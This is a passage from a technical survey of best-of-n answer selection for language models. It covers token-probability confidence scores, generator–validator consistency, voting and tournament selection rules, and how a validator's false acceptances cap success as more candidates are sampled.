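Here $L$ is the candidate's length in tokens and $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this score on Llama 3.1 8B in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* and found two weaknesses. On a set of recent math problems, selection stopped improving beyond 16 candidates. The score also favored responses that never reached an answer, such as those stuck repeating themselves. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities.

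Their alternative, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, is self-certainty. It takes into account the probabilities of all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary at each position, including those the generator didn't pick:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{LV}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The confidence score is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between an even spread over the vocabulary and the generator's actual distribution. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, a 50–50 split gives 0, an 80–20 split gives 0.22 and a 95–5 split gives 0.83. Every token counts equally, so in a real vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, the score depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of the implausible tokens are.

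Selection by self-certainty kept improving as the number of candidates rose to 64, but majority vote did better. Across four benchmarks of math and code reasoning, greedy decoding averaged 46.0%, self-certainty 52.7% and majority vote 56.2%. Giving more weight to the votes of high-certainty candidates raised the majority-vote average only slightly, to 56.5%. Self-certainty is more useful where voting fails, as in writing code, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. On a code-writing benchmark, it beat greedy decoding with both generators that Kang and colleagues tried. They did not compare it directly with trained validators.

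Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, did make that comparison for a different score. PiCSAR adds the log-probability of the candidate's reasoning $r$ to the log-probability of its final answer $a$:

$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid r, x)$$

The system gets the second term by appending an instruction to state the final answer and reading the probability of the answer the candidate gave. The first term is a sum over tokens rather than an average, so it tends to penalize long reasoning. It is also much larger in magnitude. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the first term averaged −46 for correct solutions and −67 for incorrect ones, while the second averaged −4.2 and −5.8.

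PiCSAR therefore partly measures length, which often helps because wrong solutions tend to be longer. But length is not the whole signal, since a version that divides by length still reached 51.5% on MATH500 with this generator and six candidates, compared with 53.3% for the standard version and 46.3% for majority vote.

The trained competitors were two high-ranking models from RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models. These are the averages over four generators, with six candidates per problem:

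| How the system chose | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.8% | 90.7% |
| PiCSAR | 64.5% | 90.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 65.0% | 90.5% |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | 65.7% | 91.6% |
| Coverage | 75.0% | 95.7% |

PiCSAR nearly matched both trained models without any training, though all three missed most of the available gain. Neither trained model had learned from solutions by the generators being tested, whereas the validator of Cobbe and colleagues learned from its own generator's solutions. The result shows that token probabilities can rival a general-purpose reward model on math, but not that they can replace a validator trained for the task.

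Selecting by token probabilities can also work better than asking a model for a verdict when it hasn't been trained to evaluate answers. With the same generator and six candidates, P(True) reached 47.7% on MATH500, well below PiCSAR. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) likewise found that selecting by a model's confidence in its answer worked better than selecting by its yes-or-no verdict, and attributed the difference to the model's lack of training in evaluation.

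A high probability need not reflect sound reasoning, though. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, computed confidence scores after cutting the links between reasoning steps. In one test, the model could see the question and the current step but no earlier steps. Selecting outputs by these scores was only slightly less accurate. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.4% to 32.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. It should have fallen much further if the scores depended on whether each step followed from the last. Shuffling the steps often made little difference either.

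Kim and Kim conclude that these confidence scores mainly track fluency and how typical the text is. Some individual losses are larger than the averages, such as Llama's fall from 46.2% to 39.4% on MATH500. The GSM8K results also look unreliable, because Qwen3-8B scored only 36% there but over 92% in the PiCSAR experiments. Still, a score that barely changes when the steps are out of order cannot be a close check of the argument.

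### When a model rejects its own answer

When one model serves as both generator and validator, the answers it gives in the two roles can contradict each other. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, then replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Researchers call this the generator–validator gap.

*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's verdicts agree with its own answers. The test randomizes the expected verdict, because otherwise a model that always called its answers correct would get a perfect consistency score. In some tasks, the model must give either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer, and its later verdict is consistent if it matches that request. In others, the model sees its answer and an alternative in random order and must choose the better one. Random replies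 would be consistent half the time.

GPT-4's answer and verdict agreed in 76% of cases, and those of Alpaca-30B, a much weaker model, in 60%. GPT-4's rate ranged from 95% on trivia questions to 52% on a task about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. These models are out of date, so the test is now more interesting than the percentages. The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca, without human labels, on only those examples where its answer and verdict agreed. This raised its rate of agreement above 90% and made both its answers and its verdicts more accurate.

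A model can give a wrong answer and then approve it, so consistency between generator and validator doesn't show that the answer is correct. In best-of-n selection, a separate validator helps only where it correctly departs from the ranking given by the generator's probabilities. If the two rankings were identical, the system could use the probabilities and skip the validator.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, measure the gap more finely, with two continuous scores for each possible answer. The validator's log-odds compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when a prompt asks if the answer is correct. The generator's log-odds compare the probability of writing the answer with the probability of writing anything else:

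$$\ell_V = \log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})}, \qquad \ell_G = \log\frac{p(\text{answer})}{1-p(\text{answer})}$$

For practical reasons, $\ell_G$ uses only the answer's first token. The gap is small if the two scores correlate strongly across many questions and answers, including answers the model would rarely write. The scores disagreed, for example, when Gemma 2 2B ranked "fruit" as the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

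RankAlign is also a training method for closing the gap. It takes two question–answer pairs and checks which answer the generator finds more probable. It then trains the validator to give that answer the higher probability of "Yes":

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid w) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid l)]\big)$$

In this formula, $w$ is the validation prompt for the answer with the higher generator probability, $l$ is the prompt for the other answer, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference. Unlike an ordinary preference loss, it compares the same reply, "Yes", across two prompts.

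The paper reports that this closed the gap by 31.8% on average, meaning that the correlation rose by 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. On a task about word categories, the correlation for Gemma 2 2B rose from 76.4 to 94.2, while the validator's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones fell slightly, from 97.0 to 93.5, where 50 is chance. On trivia questions, the two roles agreed more after training, but the model became much worse at both. The validator accepted only 39.8% of the correct answers, down from 63.7%, and the correct answers dropped far down the generator's own ranking.

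### Correct, or merely common

Three of the four researchers who developed RankAlign later argued that generator and validator scores should not match. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (July 2026), Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a generator's probability depends on both whether an answer is correct and how common its wording is. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will write "heart attack" far more often. A question asking for an example of a noble gas has seven correct answers, but a good generator would write "helium" more often than "oganesson".

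They derive a correction from a simplified model of an ideal agent. The agent first forms a belief about which answers are valid, then picks one of them. The probability that it writes an answer is therefore the probability $p_V$ that the answer is valid, multiplied by the chance of picking it if it is valid. Now suppose a prompt asks for an *incorrect* answer. The probability of writing the same answer is $1 - p_V$, multiplied by the chance of picking it if it is invalid. Dividing one equation by the other gives

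$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot r$$

where $p_G$ is the probability of the answer when the prompt asks for a correct one, $p_{G'}$ is its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one, and $r$ is the ratio of the two picking chances. If common wording is equally common in both situations, $r$ is about 1, and the corrected score is $\log p_G - \log p_{G'}$.

Suppose a model writes "helium" 40% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 2% of the time when asked for something that is not a noble gas. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1% and 0.005%. The raw probabilities of the two answers differ by a factor of 400, but the ratio of the first figure to the second is 20 for both, which corresponds to a 95% chance of being correct. A correction that takes less compute is to subtract the log-probability of the answer text with no question before it.

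The correction improved the generator's ranking without any training. For responses to detailed writing instructions, the correction that needs less compute raised the score for how well Gemma 2 9B's probabilities separated right from wrong from 57.5 to 81.0, and raised the correlation with the validator from 16.3 to 44.0. Part of the gap therefore came from how common the wording was. For code, the same correction raised the separation score from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4, while asking for an incorrect answer improved both.

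Rodriguez and colleagues also used the corrected score to train the generator to match the validator. On the coding task, the correlation reached 76.3, compared with 40.9 for RankAlign, and the validator did not become less accurate.

The objection matters less for math problems with a single numerical answer, where probability is not split among different wordings. This may be one reason PiCSAR works well there. The objection matters more for open-ended tasks, where raw probability favors short, generic responses over unusual ones that meet the request better. The correction might help best-of-n on such tasks, but the experiments only ranked fixed sets of responses. Some of the unusual responses were also artificial, such as correct programs with variable names changed to capitals.

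## Rules for turning scores into a choice

Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest score and ignores the rest of the pool. Other rules also count how many candidates agree, return nothing when every score is low, or stop sampling early. The choice of rule can decide the answer. Suppose a generator writes six candidates for a math problem, and they reach three different final answers:

| Final answer | Scores of the candidates that gave it | Highest score | Votes | Total score |
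|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.55 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

Selecting by highest score returns the answer 18, majority vote returns 12, and a score-weighted vote, which adds up the scores behind each answer, returns 15. The pool alone doesn't show which answer is right. The best rule depends on the kinds of mistakes the generator and the validator usually make.

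### Highest score and majority vote

Selecting by highest score takes one validator pass per candidate and works for any kind of output, including essays and programs. It fails whenever one wrong candidate outscores all the correct ones. If the 18 in the example is wrong, the other five scores can't correct it. Anthropic filtered candidates with tests and then used this rule to get Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher SWE-bench Verified score.

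Majority vote needs no validator, only a way to tell when two candidates give the same answer. It works when the generator's errors are spread across many different answers. If 30% of candidates are correct and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the vote will almost always pick the right answer from a large pool. If the generator makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that mistake.

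Korman split the GSM8K problems by whether most of the 32 candidates were correct. On the 331 problems where most were correct, majority vote chose a correct answer 99.7% of the time, and the inverse model, used as a validator, did so 92.7% of the time. On the 141 problems where correct candidates were in the minority, majority vote fell to 19.3%, slightly worse than a random pick, while the inverse model reached 38.3%. The validator therefore chose better on the hard problems and somewhat worse on the easy ones, which is why the two methods looked almost equal overall. A user without an answer key can't tell which group a problem belongs to.

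Programs rarely match word for word, so a vote on programs has to compare what they do. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. The system runs every candidate on a set of test inputs, without needing to know the correct outputs. For each input, each candidate that produces the most common output gets one vote, and the program with the most votes wins.

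An input on which all the programs agree adds a vote to each and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the choice of inputs matters more than their number. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the benchmark's own tests worked much better than 64 random ones. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a model to search for inputs on which two given programs disagree. On the Olympiad problems, its inputs worked better than even the benchmark's own. The method still relies on voting, so if most of the candidates share a bug, the buggy programs will win the vote on an input that exposes it.

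### Votes that use the scores

A score-weighted vote returns the answer $a$ with the largest total

$$\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. A lone high score can lose to several good ones, and a crowd of low-scoring candidates can lose to a smaller, better-scoring group. The rule does best when the generator's common mistakes are not the ones that the validator scores highly. It also counts three copies of the same mistake as three separate pieces of evidence, which they usually aren't.

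Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm use this rule in their system for phones. After each candidate, the system appends a short prompt asking whether the solution is correct, and a single added layer then produces a score between 0 and 1. This takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. The validator's training data came from about 7,300 MATH problems, with 16 candidates for each.

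They tested it on MATH500 with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, which got 71.0% with greedy decoding:

| Candidates | Majority vote | Score-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| 8 | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The scores helped most with two candidates. If two candidates disagree, a plain vote is tied, while the weighted vote takes the one with the higher score. With eight candidates, the weighted vote's advantage over the plain vote shrank to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between random draws. Most of the improvement over greedy decoding therefore came from voting, and the validator added a little.

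Unlike selecting the highest score, weighted voting is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Adding 0.1 to every score in the example keeps their order but changes the winner, because 12 then totals 1.80 and 15 totals 1.75. Raising every score to the fifth power makes 18 the winner, because it shrinks the lower scores much more than the highest one. Scores from a validator trained on pairs have no natural zero point, so a developer has to convert them to a suitable scale before adding them, and in choosing the conversion the developer also decides how much to trust the validator.

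Cobbe and colleagues instead ranked the candidates by score and took a vote among the answers of the top few, counting each equally. Using only the top candidate is the same as selecting by highest score, and using all of them is majority vote. In the example, the top three candidates have the answers 18, 15 and 15, so a vote among them returns 15.

With 100 candidates, letting the three to five highest-scoring ones vote on the answer worked best. With 3,200, the best number of voters was about 30. A larger pool can supply more voters without including low-ranked candidates, and a wrong answer among the top 30 can win only if enough other voters share it. The rule uses only the order of the scores, not their scale, but someone has to choose the number of voters using problems with known answers.

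### Thresholds and early stopping

A threshold lets a system decline to answer when the top score falls below it. In the example, a threshold of 0.85 still gives 18, while 0.95 gives no answer. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers but also some right ones. Applying it takes little extra computation once the scores exist, but the validator must be calibrated. A threshold does not catch a wrong candidate that the validator scores near 1.

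The same idea can save computation if the system draws candidates one at a time, rather than a fixed number, and returns the first whose score passes the threshold. Suppose the six candidates arrive in the order of the table and the threshold is 0.78. The system rejects the three 12s, accepts the first 15, and never draws the 18. The system can also use votes to decide when to stop. If it stopped once one answer led every other by two votes, it would return 12 after two draws.

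Korman compared these two stopping rules at the same average number of draws. The table covers only problems that had both right and wrong candidates among the 32.

| Average draws | Countdown, score threshold | Countdown, vote lead | GSM8K, score threshold | GSM8K, vote lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 74.7% | 69.4% |
| About 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 75.2% | 74.6% |
| About 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
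| All 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

On Countdown, the score threshold needed about four candidates to get within a point of its result with all 32. On GSM8K, it had a clear advantage only at about two candidates. The search can stop after one candidate if its score is high enough, whereas a three-vote lead takes at least three candidates and may never occur if the answers vary widely. Korman tried a range of thresholds, but a deployed system has to fix one in advance.

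Drawing candidates one at a time also means they can't be generated in parallel, so the user may wait longer even though the system does less work. Whether the saved work justifies the wait depends on the hardware. On the phones that Bondarenko and colleagues target, loading the model's weights from memory for each token takes most of the time. Candidates generated in parallel can share that loading, so stopping early would save less on those phones.

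### Comparing candidates in pairs

It may be easier for a validator to pick the better of two candidates than to score each one alone. One rule is to compare every pair and choose the candidate with the most wins. If each candidate's score didn't depend on the other candidate in the pair, this rule would choose the same winner as sorting by score. The comparisons add information only because the validator processes both candidates together and can use the differences between them.

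There is some evidence that grading candidates in pairs works better than grading them separately. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that on AIME problems, the generator alone scored 71.5%. Having a model grade each candidate separately raised this to 83.3%, and the paper's own method, which grades candidates in pairs, raised it to 90.0%. Some of the difference between the two grading methods may not come from pairing, because the pairwise method was also allowed twice as many evaluations and used expected grades rather than single discrete ones.

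The main drawback of comparing every pair of candidates is the number of comparisons, which is $N(N-1)/2$ for a pool of $N$, or 190 for a pool of 20. A knockout tournament needs only 19 for the same pool, but one mistaken comparison can eliminate the best candidate. Models also tend to favor either the first or the second candidate in the prompt, regardless of quality.

The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* is a compromise. It compares every candidate with a few front-runners, called pivots:

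1. The system arranges the $N$ candidates in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbors, which takes $N$ comparisons. Every candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position tends to cancel out.
2. It rescales the validator's grades to run from 0 to 1 and turns each comparison into shares of a win. If the grades are $R_i$ and $R_j$, candidate $i$ gets $\sigma(R_i - R_j)$ and candidate $j$ gets the rest. Grades of 0.9 and 0.6 give shares of 0.57 and 0.43.
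3. The $k$ candidates with the highest average share become the pivots.
4. The system compares every other candidate with every pivot, and the pivots with one another.
5. It averages each candidate's shares over all of its comparisons and returns the candidate with the highest average.

The total number of comparisons is at most

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 20 candidates and four pivots, that is 20 + 64 + 6 = 90 comparisons, less than half of the 190 possible pairs. The actual number is between 82 and 85, because the system skips pairs it already compared in the circle. Each comparison takes 24 evaluations at the paper's default settings, because the validator grades a pair on three criteria, eight times each.

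The weak point is choosing the pivots from just two comparisons per candidate. A good candidate compared with two other good ones may not be chosen as a pivot. It is then at a disadvantage, because most of its remaining comparisons are against the pivots, while the pivots also face weak candidates. Averaging corrects for the number of comparisons but not for the strength of the opponents.

Skipping some comparisons seems to lower the success rate only slightly in practice. In a test on Terminal-Bench V2 with 20 candidates per task, a random pick succeeded 52.6% of the time. A tournament with one pivot reached 65.8%, nine pivots reached 67.1%, and comparing all the pairs reached 67.4%. The one-pivot tournament used about a fifth as many comparisons as comparing all the pairs.

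The paper's best-known results come from much smaller pools. On Terminal-Bench V2, selecting among five attempts per task raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the pool held one attempt each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, Opus 4.5 scored highest at 76.8%, and selection reached 78.2%. A developer who would otherwise use Opus alone therefore gains 1.4 points, but must also run two more models and the validator.

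These scores are stronger evidence for the validator's grades than for the tournament. With three candidates, the opening circle already includes every pair, so the pivots can't save any comparisons. With five candidates, there are only ten pairs in total, so the pivots can save only a few.

### Selecting an answer or solving the problem again

A validator can also read all the candidates in one prompt and pick one. This takes a single call for any number of candidates that fit in the prompt. But a model that can see the question may solve it and ignore the candidates. If the validator is stronger than the generator, the result will then look like good selection.

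*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a paper on work done at Meta, measures how often this happens. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, answered multiple-choice questions about long videos eight times each. A second model then watched frames from the video, read the eight answers and picked one. The researchers added two controls:

- **Strict scoring.** A pick counts as correct only if at least one candidate gave that answer. Ordinary scoring also gives credit when the validator comes up with a correct answer that no candidate proposed.
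- **The validator on its own.** The same model answers the same questions without seeing the candidates. Subtracting this accuracy from its accuracy as a selector gives the *selection increment*, the benefit it got from the candidates.

On a benchmark called Video-Holmes, majority vote got about 59% and coverage was 78.8%. Three of the validators did as follows, under ordinary scoring:

| Validator | Alone | Selecting | Selection increment | Compared with majority vote |
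|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weakest model gained the most from seeing the candidates because it had so much room to improve, but it still did worse than a vote, which needs no second model. A large selection increment therefore doesn't show that a validator is good. The two stronger models beat the vote, but under strict scoring GPT-5.6 Sol's lead fell to 1.8 points, which is too small to be convincing given how many comparisons the researchers ran.

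The largest gain in the study was on TempCompass, a benchmark about events and motion in videos. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 87.2% when it selected from eight candidate answers, 7.94 points above majority vote. Strict scoring cut this gain by about half, with Muse at 83.3% and the vote at 79.2%. But Muse scored about 88.3% when it answered the questions itself, slightly above its 87.2% as a selector, so anyone with access to Muse would have done best to ask it directly.

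Phi-3.5-Vision also showed a bias toward the first answer option. On the EgoSchema benchmark, option A was correct for 20.2% of the questions, and Phi picked it 4.4 to 8.0 percentage points more often than that, depending on how many frames it was given. It picked the last option, E, for 13.4% of the questions, although E was correct for 23.4%. The stronger models picked A about as often as it was correct. Phi's bias was concentrated in replies that were just a letter and was not significant when it used the requested answer format, so such unreliable picks may be detectable from their form.

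No validator in the study beat majority vote when the vote was right more than about 87% of the time. On VRBench, where the vote reached 91%, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse made the results worse. The study covers only multiple-choice questions about video, and only two of its candidate pools were in this high range, so the cutoff is only a rough guide. Developers can run the same controls elsewhere by measuring the vote, the validator alone and the validator as a selector on a small set of questions with known answers, then deploying whichever does best.

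### Checking only what could change the choice

These rules all treat a candidate as a whole, but sometimes a system can check only part of it. For example, a model may be unable to judge an entire answer about a medical scan but able to confirm that the image shows a chest. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, propose a way to use a limited number of such checks.

The method starts from the majority vote and breaks the candidates into claims, such as the type of scan, the part of the body and the main finding. For each claim, it records which candidates assert it, which deny it and which don't mention it. Checking one claim can then raise the scores of some candidates and lower those of others. Confirming that the image is an X-ray can't change the choice if all the leading candidates say it is, but checking which lung is affected might if they disagree about it.

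In the ideal case, checking individual claims takes far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Six checks, one per claim, identify the right candidate, whereas checking candidates one by one would take 61 checks to have more than a 95% chance of finding it. In practice, candidates rarely cover the combinations so evenly, and checks are sometimes wrong.

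The experiments allow for both problems. The system estimates how much each possible check would raise the best score in the pool, divides by the cost of the check, and buys the one with the highest ratio. Looking up a structured fact costs 1, asking a model about one claim costs 4 and asking it about a whole answer costs 8, with a budget of 16 per question. A check moves a candidate's score $s$ according to

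$$\log\frac{s_{\text{new}}}{1-s_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} \pm \log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ describes how well that type of check separates right candidates from wrong ones, and 0.5 means not at all. The sign is positive if the result supports the candidate and negative if it contradicts it. On a dataset of radiology questions called VQA-Med, $\kappa$ was 0.715 for judgments of whole answers, so a favorable one moved a score of 0.50 to 0.715. For a model's judgment of a single claim it was only 0.539, which moved the same score to 0.539.

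With checks this weak, the gains were small. Best-of-Evidence beat majority vote by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four sets of medical questions, with 16 candidates per question. It clearly beat checking claims at random only on VQA-Med, where random checking did worse than majority vote. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ from the same questions they used to test the method.

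Running the check most likely to change the decision is a sound idea, but it works only if the checks are much more accurate than chance and at least one candidate is correct. On MedXpertQA-MM, the hardest dataset, majority vote got 1,333 questions wrong, and for 706 of them none of the 16 candidates was correct.

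## How the validator's errors limit success

A validator can reject a correct candidate or accept a wrong one. More sampling makes up for the rejections, because it will probably produce another correct candidate. But it also produces more wrong candidates, so it doesn't make up for the wrong acceptances. Success therefore plateaus below coverage, at a level that depends on the validator and the difficulty of the question.

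### The precision ceiling

Iyengar derives this height for a validator that simply accepts or rejects each candidate. For a single question, the formula needs three rates:

- $p$, the solve rate: the probability that a candidate is correct.
- $t$, the true acceptance rate: the share of correct candidates that the validator accepts.
- $f$, the *false acceptance rate*: the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

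A new candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$. It is wrong but accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The validator therefore accepts a candidate with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$ and rejects it with probability $1-s$.

Suppose the system returns the first candidate that the validator accepts. For candidate number $j$ to be a correct final answer, the validator must reject the $j-1$ candidates before it, and candidate $j$ must be both correct and accepted. The probability of this is $(1-s)^{j-1}a$. Adding up these probabilities for a pool of $n$ gives

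$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (1-s)^{j-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^n\big)$$

Choosing at random among the accepted candidates gives the same result, because the order of the candidates is already random. If the validator rejects the whole pool, the system returns nothing, and the formula counts that as a failure.

The part in parentheses is the probability that the validator accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as the pool grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Success cannot exceed this share, so it is called the *precision ceiling*.

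If a generator solves a question 30% of the time, and a validator accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, then $a = 0.27$ and $s = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41$. The ceiling on success is $0.27/0.41$, or about 66%.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success with this validator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 66% |

With one candidate, the validator slightly lowers the success rate, because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other candidate to choose. By ten candidates, success has almost reached the ceiling, so further sampling adds little.

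The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted candidates, the ratio of correct to wrong ones is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

The validator multiplies the generator's odds of a correct answer by $t/f$, which is 4.5 in this example. On a question that the generator solves only 1% of the time, the same validator has a ceiling of 4.3%, although coverage approaches 100%. The ceiling can therefore be high on a benchmark's easy questions and very low on its hard ones, a difference that an average hides.

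The odds also show that a strict validator is worthwhile only when the pool is large enough to make up for the correct candidates it rejects. Suppose a developer raises the acceptance threshold so that the validator accepts only 45% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. The ceiling rises from 66% to 91%. Success with one candidate falls from 27% to 13.5%, and with four candidates it is still lower than before, at 43%. With ten candidates it is higher than before, at 73%.

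A low false acceptance rate does little harm in small pools. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $nf$, where $n$ is the number of candidates and $f$ is the false acceptance rate. With five candidates and a rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points. Iyengar assumes throughout that candidates for the same question are independent draws and does not model near-duplicate answers.

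### When the highest score wins

Best-of-n has no acceptance threshold, and as the pool grows, the score of the candidate it returns approaches the top of the validator's range. Iyengar proves that the success rate then tends toward the fraction of the highest-scoring candidates that are correct, regardless of the validator's precision on the other candidates it accepts.

The limit can be above or below $a/s$. Consider two validators that both match the rates in the worked example, so a simple accept/reject rule would have a ceiling of 66% with either one. Both give their top score to 5% of all candidates. With validator A, 90% of those top-scoring candidates are correct. With validator B, only 40% are. The remaining accepted candidates share a single middle score, and the rejected ones share a low score. If the system breaks ties at random, the success rates are:

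| Candidates | Accept/reject, either validator | Highest score, validator A | Highest score, validator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 58% | 61% | 56% |
| 10 | 66% | 73% | 57% |
| 100 | 66% | 90% | 40% |

As the pool grows, success on a given question never falls under the accept/reject rule, but it can fall under the highest-score rule, as it does for validator B. With four candidates the two validators look similar, because most pools of that size contain no top-scoring candidate. A developer who tested only small pools would therefore have little warning that success could fall in large ones.

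Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of best-of-n and rejection sampling on a given question depends exactly on the shape of the validator's ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the threshold moves. They also find that rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-n for the same compute. Iyengar found the opposite on SWE-bench Verified, where picking the highest-scoring attempt beat every fixed threshold once there were at least two attempts, and by 4.4 points with 16. This is probably because Iyengar used pools of a fixed size and counted it as a failure when no attempt passed the threshold, whereas rejection sampling normally continues until an attempt passes.

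The top of the score range is also hard to measure because few candidates score that high. Iyengar used six attempts per issue to forecast best-of-16 results on SWE-bench Verified, and the forecast was 2.4 points too high. When Iyengar assumed bell-curve tails instead of using the measured ones, the forecast was 7.4 points too low. Whether larger pools help or hurt can therefore depend on a few unusual candidates.

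### Ceilings in real data

Coverage can far exceed success. Iyengar put Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of 128 MATH problems at 61% for ten attempts. Thousands of attempts raised coverage of the same problems to 98%, but the share that majority vote answered correctly stayed near 43%, because the generator's most common answer was wrong for more than half of them.

A threshold also lowered success in a small pool when the validator was real. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of issues in one attempt. A language model then estimated the probability that each patch was correct, and the system discarded patches that scored below 0.5. Success fell to 25.1% because this removed nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold used no validator for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter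 one for four or more.

Iyengar also fitted the formula to a small number of samples per problem and used it to predict success in pools of up to 8,192. With a simulated validator that accepted about 10% of wrong answers, the formula's average error was 1.9 points. A power-law curve fitted to the same samples had an average error of 7.6 points, because it kept rising after success had leveled off. With real tests on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the formula's advantage shrank to 0.6 points. For highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified, the power-law curve was more accurate, with an average error of 1.6 points against the formula's 3.3.

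The advantage on CodeContests was small partly because the errors were concentrated in a few problems. The tests accepted no wrong programs for most problems but many for others, so an average false acceptance rate describes neither group well.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a validator's false acceptances put a ceiling on success that no compute budget can overcome. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, with the original tests as the validator. They then used the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites to check which programs were really correct.

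In one exercise, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. One generated program returned them but rounded each one down to a whole number. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite. Resampling can't detect this kind of mistake because the program already passes the original tests.

A weak model therefore can't always catch up with a strong one by trying more often. Suppose 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct. A strong model that succeeds 85% of the time in a single attempt will beat it, however many attempts the weak model gets. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with repeated attempts.

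They also considered what happens when a wrong answer costs more than no answer, as a hidden bug in working software might. Their theoretical model divides exercises into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and no answer scores zero, the average score works out as follows:

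| Maximum attempts | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0.43 |

The best limit is two attempts. If the tests reject both, the exercise is almost certainly hard, and on hard exercises a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right. Each additional attempt still raises the success rate, but it raises the rate of wrong answers more.

Experiments with real samples gave similar results. With a penalty four times as large as the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With smaller penalties, the best number was much higher for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways, such as not following instructions about naming and comments.

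These models are now old, and HumanEval's original tests are unusually sparse, so the specific numbers probably don't apply to current systems. The reasoning still applies wherever a validator accepts some wrong answers and a wrong answer does harm.

### Stronger generators and fixed checks

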